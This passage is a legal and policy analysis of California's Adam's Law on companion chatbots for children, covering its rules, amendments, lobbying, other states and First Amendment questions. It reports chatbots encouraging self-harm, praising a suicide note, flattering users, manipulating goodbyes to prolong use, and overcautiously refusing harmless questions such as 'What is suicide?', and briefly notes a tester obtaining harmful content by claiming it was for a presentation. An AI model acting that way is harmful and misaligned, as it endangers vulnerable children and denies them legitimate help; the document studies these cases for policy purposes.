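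Children's accounts start with push notifications off and chatbot use limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. If no parent has linked an account, they stay in place, even for a 17-year-old. The daily limit covers all of one operator's companion chatbots, so a child who reaches it can still use another company's.

Persistent memory, meaning the use of earlier conversations in later ones, is also off. A chatbot may still remember preferences and information needed to keep the child safe. The rule for users aged 16 and 17 is looser and awkwardly written. It appears to let an operator turn memory on by default if the operator has effective safeguards, for example against bringing up earlier conversations on risky topics. These users can also return to stored conversations, as long as the operator doesn't use those conversations to build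 a lasting profile.

Operators must also periodically remind children, in language they can understand, that they are dealing with an AI system, though the law doesn't define "periodically". Operators can't sell children's personal information. They also can't use what a child reveals in a conversation to target advertising, except that an ad may reflect interest the child has expressed in a product during the same session.

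### The fourteen behaviours

The most detailed content rules are in a list of things that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from doing with a child:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others;
2. trying to diagnose or treat the child's physical, mental or behavioural health, unless it is a federally regulated medical device designed for this;
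3. engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child;
4. depicting the child or anyone else in such material, including in a sexual deepfake;
5. discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about a health or safety concern;
6. discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
7. claiming to be sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human;
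8. asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep up the relationship;
9. helping to show advertising that breaks the law's other rules, though it may recommend a product if the user explicitly asks;
10. expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child;
11. claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship;
12. encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
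13. using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context;
14. encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide their use.

A separate clause says that the list doesn't prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances.

Unlike AB 1064, the law regulates an operator's efforts rather than a chatbot's capabilities. A forbidden reply isn't automatically a violation if the operator took reasonable measures to prevent it. This largely addresses Newsom's objection to the earlier bill, although the law doesn't specify which measures are enough.

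### Audits and lawsuits

Existing chatbots need an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029, and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An operator sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can demand the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue, but only over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and the fourteen behaviours. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. A family therefore can't sue under this law just because the operator skipped an audit or sold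 the child's data.

The law also repeals SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the reminders every three hours. The repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July. So California will apparently have no chatbot-specific reminder rule for children during those six months, though SB 243's general disclosure rule and suicide protocol will still apply.

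### What changed between June and September 2026

Legislators amended SB 1119 on 25 June, 17 August and 28 August. The June draft differed from the signed law in several ways.

| Subject | June draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | No excessive praise or flattery disproportionate to the context |
| Memory | Operator deletes conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to memory | Memory off by default, with looser rules at 16 and 17 |
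| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off at all hours by default |
| Alerts to linked parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | For an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and the operator may offer a crisis line instead |
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified release |
| Audits | Every year | Every two years, after a first audit by 2029 |
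| Punitive damages | Available | No longer mentioned |

The June draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement. Validation was "excessively" sycophantic if it was likely to impair the user's ability to make their own decisions. An operator would have had to judge both why its chatbot agreed with a child and how the agreement affected the child. The final wording requires neither judgment, so it is easier to apply to a transcript. But people will still disagree about how much praise is excessive, for example when a 13-year-old shares a first poem.

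The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, had called the sycophancy rule too vague and warned that it might violate the First Amendment. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted legislators to name specific conduct instead. The final law partly did this by adding the rules on romantic interest, special relationships, emotional reliance and hiding use from parents. Those additions also responded to supporters who thought the bill was too weak. A teachers' union, CFT, had asked for a ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. It got the restriction on romance, but the law still allows a chatbot to act as a child's friend.

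### What the companies wanted

The coalition's April letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), opposed the bill unless it was amended. The coalition objected to letting public prosecutors recover punitive damages without proof of harm and to letting outside researchers see audit reports. It also doubted that anyone could say what would severely upset a "reasonable child", given how much children differ. Legislators eventually dropped the punitive damages and the researchers' access but kept the "reasonable child" standard. They also adopted the coalition's proposed wording on privacy and discrimination almost exactly.

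TechNet complained that operators would have to follow two overlapping sets of rules for minors. The partial repeal of SB 243 largely fixed that overlap. The bill kept its fixed time limits, which TechNet also opposed because they would apply equally to a companion app and a 17-year-old's homework assistant.

OpenAI, by contrast, "strongly" supported the bill, including the age checks and audits, in its letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It said that its own rules for teenagers already prohibited romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims to be human or sentient. Its support is less surprising because much of the law would require OpenAI to do what it says it already does. OpenAI also stressed the value of memory for making learning support more useful over time and recognising worrying patterns, and praised legislators for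 preserving "responsible uses" of it.

OpenAI's influence on the final text is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* relays a Politico report that the company's chief executive tried to speak to the governor in the last week of August. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly. The amendments of 28 August narrowed families' right to sue, but the reporting doesn't establish that OpenAI asked for this.

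### New York and other states

By July 2026 New York's legislature had passed S 9051, which builds on the language of AB 1064, the California bill Newsom had rejected. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego and Parent Collective wanted California to copy parts of S 9051. The Assembly committee's staff suggested aligning the two bills to meet requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. New York's governor can veto a bill after the legislature passes it, so passage alone didn't make S 9051 law.

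The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) lists eleven states that had passed such laws by June, including California, New York, Oregon, Washington and Colorado. The laws have much in common, especially the requirement to notify users that they are talking to a machine, but they also differ in important ways.

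Oregon's SB 1546 relies more on private lawsuits. According to Truyo (2026), a compliance company, it lets individuals sue for statutory damages, which are fixed sums that don't require proof of the size of a loss. Adam's Law instead requires a family to prove actual harm.

Washington's HB 2225, as proposed, included a ban on "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). This ban is broader than California's list because it could cover techniques that legislators hadn't thought of, but it gives companies less guidance.

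Eichen and Leong explain that Colorado's law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. An operator therefore can't avoid age checks there by protecting every user, as it can in California.

### Industry drafting

In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled Oregon's law but were easier on companies. Five exempted chatbots inside another service, which could have excluded popular products from Meta and Google. The bills also limited lawsuits, and some left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Several protected children only if the user had an account or the company knew, or was reasonably certain, that the user was a minor.

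Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a Hawaii hearing. Similar wording alone doesn't prove that a company wrote a bill, because legislators often copy from one another. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said it hadn't seen a model bill and objected to Hawaii's wording on minors, which it thought might force companies to check ages or collect more data. But NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported in September that tech companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

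Advocates have also been writing bills. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for state legislators, treats chatbots as products. Consumer groups in several states have endorsed it.

### Congress

Federal legislators have considered both blocking state AI laws and passing stricter rules than the states have. In June 2025, while SB 243 was pending, a budget bill in Congress included a moratorium on state AI laws. Padilla told Axios (2025) that he couldn't think of anything "more irresponsible or stupid". On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

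In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. As introduced, it would have barred companies from providing AI companions to minors and required chatbot companies to verify users' ages. The ban would have been stricter than AB 1064 because it would have applied no matter how safe a company made its companions.

President Trump returned to the idea of overriding state laws in December 2025, when he signed an executive order calling for a national framework that would displace many state AI laws. But in the order he told officials not to propose displacing the states' child safety protections. Even if Congress also spared those protections, people could still dispute which parts of a chatbot law count as child safety. For example, an operator that gives every user the protections in Adam's Law also restricts what adults can do.

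OpenAI has supported state bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. On 31 August 2026, the day Adam's Law passed, OpenAI's vice president for global policy still described California as acting "in the absence of federal action" (O'Leary, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, 2026).

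## What the evidence of harm to young users shows, and whether it would satisfy a court

If a court applies strict scrutiny to Adam's Law, California will have to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech is necessary to solve it, which it failed to do in *Brown*. The legislature's own record won't help, and challengers will probably quote the California Senate Judiciary Committee staff, who wrote in April 2026 that the full effects on people, "especially children", of turning to AI in place of human connection "are unknown".

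But the law targets particular behaviours, and the evidence varies widely between them. Researchers know much more about whether chatbots behave in these ways than about how much the behaviour hurts children.

### What children say they use chatbots for

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. The survey found that 64% used chatbots. Over half had used them for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

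Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, gives a higher figure for personal uses than Pew does. Among children who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. That question was broader than Pew's, and the percentage leaves out children who don't use AI. Only 5% of all the children surveyed said they would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem.

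Estimates of AI companion use depend on the definition. The 2025 survey reported in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* counted ChatGPT as a companion when teenagers used it to talk about their day or share feelings. In that survey, 80% of the teenagers put real friendships first. A Minnesota report cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimates that roughly half of teenagers use companions, with 11% using them daily.

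In the March survey, 17% of chatbot users reported that a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a research review by Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), describes a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

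If those answers are accurate, the problem is widespread. But they are teenagers' own accounts, and a survey can't show what the chatbot wrote. Teenagers might count a blunt answer about self-harm as encouragement, or be too ashamed to mention a real case.

Surveys are even less useful for showing causation. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. It acknowledges that lonely children may use AI more, or that something else may cause both.

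### Researchers posing as teenagers

Researchers can test what a chatbot writes without involving a child. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues held 75 conversations with 25 chatbots, posing as teenagers facing suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

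The general assistants' responses were judged appropriate in 83.3% of cases, compared with 22.2% for the companion chatbots. The general assistants referred the teenager to a specific source of help in 73.3% of conversations, and the companions in 11.1%. This gap would help a state because it suggests that companion companies could have done much better with the technology available in 2025.

*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) describes a test of how ten therapy and companion bots responded to six harmful proposals from fictional teenagers. The bots endorsed almost a third of the proposals overall, and the two companion bots endorsed 58%. All ten reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three missed the meaning of a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity". Nagata and colleagues add that 90% of the bots supported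 a depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from other people.

Newer models respond better to explicit statements of suicidal thoughts, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026). They still tend to miss warning signs spread over several messages, which is often how teenagers reveal such thoughts. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a researcher posing as a 13-year-old got harmful content 44% of the time, in some cases by saying that the question was for a presentation.

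The results on eating are more mixed. In Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues' *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas* (2026), a fictional teenager repeatedly asked how to lose weight quickly. The chatbots' replies were sympathetic but explained why this was a bad idea at that age. Nagata and colleagues are more critical, because the answers in the study often reflected social ideals about bodies and not clinical advice. That is a reason to want better answers, but not good evidence that chatbots cause eating disorders in children.

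Tests like these can't show how often real children receive harmful replies, because the researchers choose situations in which a chatbot is likely to fail. Zuromski and colleagues found no study of young people's real conversations with chatbots about suicide, and none that followed young users to see whether chatbots affected their suicide risk. The tests also go out of date. Brewster and colleagues finished theirs by July 2025, so a court hearing a challenge in 2027 should want results for the models children are using then.

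Chatbots can also be too cautious. Zuromski and colleagues describe models that refused to answer harmless questions such as "What is suicide?" It is also unclear how much referring users to a crisis line helps. In one study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis, none had called the line the chatbot suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Nobody has studied whether young people follow such referrals.

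### Trials and follow-up studies

The best way to find out whether chatbots cause loneliness or dependence is to assign people to use them at random, so that lonely people don't end up mostly in one group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

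OpenAI and MIT ran another trial, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). It compared voice with text, and personal conversations with other tasks. It measured loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The design can show whether one kind of chatbot is worse than another, but not whether people would be better off without one.

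Neither trial was designed to study children, who may react differently because they are more sensitive to social approval. Three weeks is also short compared with the months that some teenagers in the lawsuits spent talking to a chatbot. An ethics board would probably hesitate to let researchers assign 13-year-olds to an AI companion for a year, so a state may never have evidence from an ideal experiment.

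Researchers have run trials with adolescents, mostly to test whether chatbots can help them. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed trials of chatbots meant to relieve mental distress and promote healthy behaviour among adolescents and young adults. Chatbots built for treatment usually have clinical oversight, so neither side can assume that Character.AI would have the same effects.

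The longest follow-up study of companion users supports the state's concern only weakly. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more socially engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

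The effect through this route was tiny, about a fiftieth of a standard deviation in well-being for each standard deviation of engagement. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so the results can't show whether chatbots displaced friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots.

One study did follow minors, and its findings weigh against the state's theory that chatbots harm them. Nagata and colleagues report that among Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. This suggests that much of the link between heavy use and unhappiness comes from unhappy children seeking company, although chatbots could still harm an anxious child.

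### Flattery, affection and long goodbyes

Experiments on particular ways of talking are more useful for a law like California's, because they test something close to what it restricts. The best known is the Stanford study of flattery by Cheng and colleagues, which the legislature cited. It found that AI validated bad behaviour 49% more often than people did. This is a relative difference, so if people had approved of 40 stories out of 100, AI would have approved of about 60.

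More important for a court, the Assembly committee reports that a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. Users also trusted such an AI more and were more eager to use it again. This is evidence that flattery causes a change in attitude shortly after a conversation, but the committee doesn't mention any results for minors or any lasting injury.

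In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two chatbot conversations about a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among the children who chose one or both, 66.8% preferred the affectionate version and 13.8% the plainer one. The children also trusted the affectionate chatbot more and felt closer to it, but did not find it significantly more helpful.

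In one study, children who preferred the affectionate version of a chatbot conversation had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plainer one. This style may therefore appeal most to the children a state worries about. But the children only read a conversation, in a study that took about 15 minutes, and feeling close to a chatbot isn't an injury, just as feeling close to a character in a novel isn't.

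*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six companion apps responded to goodbyes with manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These replies made people stay longer. The experiment sampled the general population, but it tested almost exactly the behavior covered by California's rule against discouraging breaks.

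### What the deaths can prove

Besides Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, the Assembly committee lists 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado and a 17-year-old in Georgia who confided in ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Juliana's family alleges that Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her isolation and had sexual conversations with her.

Chat logs in such cases are the best evidence of what chatbots have written to real children in danger. They can also show how long a conversation went on and whether the company's software detected the risk, but not what the child would have done without the chatbot. The families' lawyers also choose which passages to quote in a complaint. Nagata and colleagues conclude that current evidence doesn't establish that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

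*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a review of 36 cases reported in the media, in which adolescents suffered a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. Journalists are more likely to report a teenager's death than a conversation with a chatbot that persuaded a teenager to call a friend, so nobody can calculate a risk from these cases, even by collecting more of them.

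### Evidence of benefit

A court will also consider what children might lose. In the Pew survey, 26% of all teenagers called chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork and another 25% somewhat helpful, while 3% found them of little or no help. These answers show that many teenagers value the speech, but they don't prove that anyone learned more.

Some of the benefits come from the personal conversations that worry legislators. According to Common Sense Media, 40% of children who use AI have practised conversations or social skills with it. Of those who had discussed their feelings with it, 39% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that even short-term use can reduce loneliness. A broad ban on emotional conversation would therefore burden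 some speech that helps children.

### Compared with the video game record

California has weaker evidence of lasting psychological harm from companion chatbots than it had for violent video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which it lost in 2011. In his dissent in that case, Justice Breyer could cite randomised experiments and studies that followed young people over time. The chatbot trials either found little effect or didn't concern children, and the study that followed minors suggests that distress comes before dependence. The majority in *Brown* held that "ambiguous proof" was not enough, so this evidence shouldn't be enough either.

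The record on encouraging self-harm is stronger. The games research measured effects such as children making louder noises a few minutes after playing, whereas these cases involve children who died after a chatbot had discussed suicide with them. The state also has a better answer to Justice Scalia's point that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects. Unlike a cartoon, a chatbot can reply to a child who has just said that he wants to die, as a person could, and the law already punishes some people who urge a particular person to commit suicide.

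The evidence on flattery is closer to the evidence the Court rejected in *Brown*, because it shows a small, immediate effect that friends, advertisers and horoscopes might also have.

| Rule in Adam's Law | Best evidence for it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No encouragement of self-harm | Chat logs, tests and teenagers' own reports | No measure of how often it leads to injury |
| Crisis referrals | Brewster and colleagues' comparison of companions and general assistants | Nobody knows whether young people follow the referrals |
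| No discouraging breaks | The audit of companion apps' replies to goodbyes | Staying longer isn't in itself an injury |
| No claims of emotion or a special relationship | Kim and colleagues' experiment with children | No measure of harm |
| No excessive flattery | The Stanford experiments | No known results for minors or lasting effects |
| No encouraging emotional reliance | Zhang and colleagues' follow-up study | Adults only, a tiny effect and an unclear direction |

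Some judges may accept less evidence, as Judge Clay did in the Ohio case even under strict scrutiny. A content-neutral rule would face only intermediate scrutiny. A judge applying that standard could reason as the Ninth Circuit did about private accounts, and infer from Zhang and colleagues' results that children who spend less time with an AI companion will spend more time with people.

Even then, the rule has to fit the harm, and the Nebraska judge thought his state's law did not fit. California could face the same objection, since Adam's Law can cover a general assistant that a child uses only for homework. Nagata and colleagues found that poor mental health was linked mainly to using AI for social or emotional needs. Using AI to learn was generally not linked to poor mental health, and in some studies it was linked to better mental health.

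## Testing the rules on what a chatbot may say to a child

The amount of evidence California needs depends on which rule it is defending, because the First Amendment applies very differently to the fourteen behaviours listed in Adam's Law. No court appears to have ruled on any part of this list, which isn't in force yet, or on a similar list in another state, although an early trial court order could easily have gone unnoticed.

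The legislature's staff offered little help. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) discussed the First Amendment only in connection with notices and advertising. The Assembly's staff argued that AI output probably isn't protected speech. If they are right, nearly every rule on the list is safe from a First Amendment challenge. The rules face a harder test if the output is speech, or if the child has a right to receive it.

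### Obscene and abusive sexual material

Two rules deal with obscene matter and sexual abuse material, including sexual deepfakes. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity even among adults, so California needs only a rational reason to keep it from children, and the state plainly has one.

The law restricts less sexual material than the Constitution would allow. It takes its definition of "obscene matter" from the part of the criminal code that applies to adults, although *Ginsberg* lets a state use a broader definition for minors. The obscenity rule therefore wouldn't stop a chatbot from sending a 12-year-old a sexually explicit story with just enough literary value to fall outside the adult definition. Adam's Law also repeals SB 243's protection of known minors against sexually explicit images. The rule against romantic interest fills part of the gap, and California's older law against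 giving minors harmful matter may too.

The phrase "sexual abuse material" is less secure. The law defines *child* sexual abuse material, but the two rules leave out the word "child". Sexual images of real children are unprotected, but written descriptions of abuse generally aren't in that category. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban that covered computer-generated images even if they weren't obscene and involved no real child. Read broadly, the phrase could stop a chatbot from discussing Maya Angelou's *I Know Why the Caged Bird Sings*, which describes her rape as a child and which many schools assign. A judge would probably avoid that result by reading the phrase to mean child sexual abuse material as the law defines it. A deepfake of a real classmate is a much easier case for the state, because it injures someone who never agreed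 to appear in it.

### *Chiles v. Salazar* and the rule on treatment

One rule bars a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioural health. Whether this rule is constitutional depends largely on *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided 8–1 on 31 March 2026.

A regulatory board could fine a counsellor, put her on probation or take away her licence for breaking Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. Two lower courts treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct and asked only whether it was rational. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that they should have applied a far more demanding test. The law favoured one viewpoint because it let Chiles help a client accept being gay or go through a gender transition, but not help a client who wanted to change.

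Gorsuch compared Colorado's defence with California's prosecution of Paul Cohen, who wore a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse corridor. California had charged him with disturbing the peace, but he had only displayed the words. "The First Amendment is no word game," Gorsuch wrote. He also rejected an analogy with medical licensing, because licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications professionals need, not the opinions they may express. He pointed out that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a disorder, and that on Colorado's theory a state could then have stopped counsellors from affirming gay clients.

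Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented alone, reasoning that a state keeps its power to ban a dangerous treatment even when a professional delivers it in words. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, and SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

California's rule on treatment is easier to defend than Colorado's. It covers every diagnosis, so it doesn't favour one side of a medical debate. Justice Kagan, in her separate opinion, suggested a less demanding test for rules of this kind. The rule also works somewhat like a licence. A chatbot designed for treatment can qualify for an exemption if the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device, and the rule then doesn't restrict its medical opinions.

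Nobody needs a licence to tell a friend that her rash looks like poison ivy, and Colorado conceded that life coaches could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. California's law doesn't define "diagnose" or "treat". If a girl described a sore throat with white spots, a chatbot might tell her that it could be strep and that she should see a doctor, which is useful advice but arguably also an attempt at diagnosis. Teaching a nervous boy a breathing exercise before an exam might count as treatment. The law has an exception for age-appropriate information, but it covers abuse, neglect, bullying and "other unsafe circumstances", which don't obviously include a sore throat.

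The exemption for medical devices is muddled too. It appears to require the FDA to regulate the chatbot under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, which isn't a law about medical devices. A court could uphold the rule by reading it to cover only chatbots that offer professional judgement in place of a clinician. Without that limit, the rule would keep children from health information they could find in any library, and would probably be unconstitutional.

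### Encouraging self-harm, drugs or harm to others

Unlike the rule on treatment, the rule on encouragement has the defect of being one-sided, since a chatbot may talk a child out of drinking but not into it. California can reply that the rule restricts what the chatbot urges a particular child to do, not the ideas it may discuss. The chatbot could still explain David Hume's defence of suicide or write a story about a drunk. Laws against soliciting a crime are also one-sided, and *Chiles* leaves room for restrictions on speech closely tied to separately unlawful conduct.

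However, suicide, self-harm and extreme dieting generally aren't crimes, which also makes it hard for California to rely on incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech is incitement only if it is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. In that case, the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the government.

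Even an extreme conversation with a chatbot may not meet that test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes a 23-year-old in Texas who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for four hours with a loaded gun in his car. ChatGPT called him a "king" and praised his suicide note. The danger was imminent, but suicide wasn't a crime, and there is no suggestion that anyone at OpenAI wanted him to die. Many of the alleged conversations with children went on for months, so a state would often have trouble proving imminence as well.

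Prosecutors have had some success against people who urged others to kill themselves, but the courts have disagreed about the reasoning. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman, offered people false suicide pacts and pressed them to kill themselves. Two of them, a man in England and an 18-year-old student in Canada, did so. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide.

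In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court held that Melchert-Dinkel's speech was neither incitement nor part of another crime, because suicide is legal. It then applied strict scrutiny and struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide, which could cover someone who merely expressed support for another person's decision. It upheld the ban on assisting suicide, even through words alone, because that ban covers speech that is directed at a particular person and helps them carry out the suicide. A judge later convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the Englishman.

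Massachusetts had no such statute, so the prosecutors in *Commonwealth v. Carter* charged Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter. Her boyfriend had begun a suicide attempt in his truck and then got out, and she told him over the phone to get back in. The state's highest court held that her words were integral to the crime of recklessly causing his death. It distinguished her campaign of pressure from, for example, a family's discussion with a dying relative about ending his life. This reasoning is in tension with *Chiles*, because Carter was miles away and committed the crime only through words. Still, few judges would want to hold that the First Amendment protected that call.

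Adam's Law uses the verb "encouraging", which Minnesota's court struck down, and omits "assisting", which the court upheld. The difference could matter in a case like Adam Raine's. According to his parents' complaint, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, ChatGPT assessed in its last exchange with him whether his preparations would work, and also told him that he wanted to die because he was tired of being strong. Under the Minnesota ruling, the first reply looks like assistance, which a state may forbid, while the second is more like encouragement. California could improve its law by adding "assisting", although technical help for a child who has just announced a suicide plan may well count as encouragement anyway.

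California can argue more convincingly than Minnesota could that its rule is narrowly tailored. Minnesota's statute applied to everyone, including adults who sincerely believed in a right to die, while California's rule covers a commercial product talking to a child. A suicidal 13-year-old would probably lose nothing if a chatbot couldn't urge him to kill himself. A family that sues must also prove actual harm, much like the malpractice plaintiffs whom Gorsuch distinguished from Colorado's regulators. Public prosecutors don't have to prove harm, so the penalties they seek are more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A judge who considers the rule viewpoint-based might still strike it down, but a judge would more likely find a way to uphold the part about suicide and self-harm.

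The rest of the rule is less carefully drafted. "Narcotics" can include codeine prescribed after surgery, and the rule on alcohol has no exception for communion wine. "Disordered eating" is clearer because the law ties it to clinical standards. The oddest part forbids encouraging a child to cause "severe emotional harm to others". If a 16-year-old asks whether to leave a boyfriend who says he can't live without her, a chatbot might violate this part by saying yes. A court could strike down that phrase and keep the rest, because Adam's Law has a severability clause.

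### Claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion

When a chatbot falsely tells a child that it is human, the falsehood alone doesn't remove First Amendment protection. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, a lie Congress had made a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Four of the six justices applied a test close to strict scrutiny. The other two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny but thought a narrower law could achieve the same purpose. All six accepted that a government can punish lies that cause more specific harm, as in fraud, perjury and defamation.

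A chatbot's claim to be human is more dangerous than Alvarez's boast. A child who believes it may reveal secrets, pay for a subscription or try to meet the supposed person. The claim is also a false description of a product, which consumer law has long punished companies for making. An operator could argue that a notice would be enough, since the four justices in *Alvarez* preferred correcting lies to banning them. But a notice does little good if the chatbot keeps contradicting it. This part of the rule should therefore survive a First Amendment challenge.

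The ban on claims to be sentient, conscious or "capable of emotion" is harder to defend, because philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be conscious and what would count as evidence. California lets a chatbot deny that it has feelings but not assert that it does, so the state seems to be taking a side on an unsettled question. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch warned against turning prevailing opinion into "enforced conformity".

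California's best reply is that a company shouldn't make claims about its product that it can't support. Whether or not machines can be conscious, a company has no good evidence that its chatbot misses a child when she logs off. The rule also lets a chatbot set out the arguments for machine consciousness, or answer that it doesn't know whether it is conscious. It could presumably play a robot in a story who insists on being alive, as long as the child understands that the character is speaking. A judge may well uphold the rule if she reads it as a ban on unsupported product claims, but probably won't if she reads it as a ban on an opinion.

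### Romance, special understanding, reliance and flattery

States will probably describe these four behaviours as techniques rather than ideas. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies calling flattering and delusional outputs "dark patterns", according to the Assembly committee. The June draft of Adam's Law took its test for excessive flattery from the definition of "dark pattern" in California's privacy law.

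The dark-pattern comparison works for a hidden cancel button, because the button frustrates customers whatever the surrounding text says. But a chatbot's praise affects a child only because she reads and believes it, so calling it a dark pattern looks like the relabelling that the court rejected in *Chiles*.

The rule against expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child is the easiest of the four to defend. It is fairly clear, and it doesn't stop a chatbot from giving dating advice or discussing *Wuthering Heights*. The state can plausibly say that a declaration of love to a 12-year-old is an attempt to start a relationship rather than a contribution to any debate. But the Assembly staff went too far if they meant that an adult would usually be liable for saying the same thing. A much older stranger's nonsexual declaration of love to a 17-year-old is alarming, but it isn't ordinarily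 a crime.

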